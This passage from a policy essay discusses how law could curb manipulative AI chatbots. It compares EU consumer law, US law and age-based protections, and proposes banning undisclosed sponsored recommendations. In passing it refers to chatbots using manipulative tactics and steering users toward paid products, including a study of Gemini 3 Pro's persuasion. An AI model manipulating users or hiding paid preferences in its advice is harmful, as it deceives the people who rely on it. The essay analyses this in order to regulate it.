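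The shopper would still have to suffer significant harm, which an overpriced loan might cause but a disappointing novel would not. EU consumer law is more useful here because it prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. Authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and the guidelines cite a 2024 judgment that cognitive biases may still impair such a consumer's decisions. In the United States, the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices may also apply, but the companion laws exclude customer-service bots.

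### Fixed groups or rules for everyone?

A law is easier to follow when it protects a fixed group, such as minors. A company can ask for a user's age and change its settings, but it would have to guess whether someone is lonely, tired or too trusting. A regulator can also check whether the company treated minors differently without proving that a particular argument changed a particular person's mind. If the main concern is how badly people are harmed, there is a good case for giving children extra protection before anyone has measured their susceptibility.

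The disadvantage is that these rules don't protect anyone outside the group. A user loses the protection for minors on her eighteenth birthday, though her judgment is the same as the day before. Age checks also require people to give companies more personal information, and protecting every user who might be susceptible would require far more.

Rules on persuasion techniques avoid these problems but are harder to enforce. Manipulative tactics did not clearly make Gemini 3 Pro more persuasive on policy issues, so a regulator who counted such tactics could punish an ineffective chatbot and miss a more persuasive one that gave only true but one-sided facts.

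A rule on techniques can be as clear as an age limit if it names a specific act. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes a ban in Article 5, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of a person without explicit consent. An authority does not have to show that the image distorted anyone's behavior or caused significant harm. Lawmakers could similarly ban specific acts of persuasion, such as recommending a product without disclosing that the seller paid for it, or giving an agent a hidden preference about the advice it is meant to give.

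Such a rule would cover both the professional and the shopper without requiring anyone to decide who is vulnerable. Disclosure alone may not be enough, since labels had little effect in the bookshop experiment. For purchases where a mistake is expensive, such as loans and medical treatments, the rule could also require the chatbot to describe unsponsored options in as much detail as sponsored ones.
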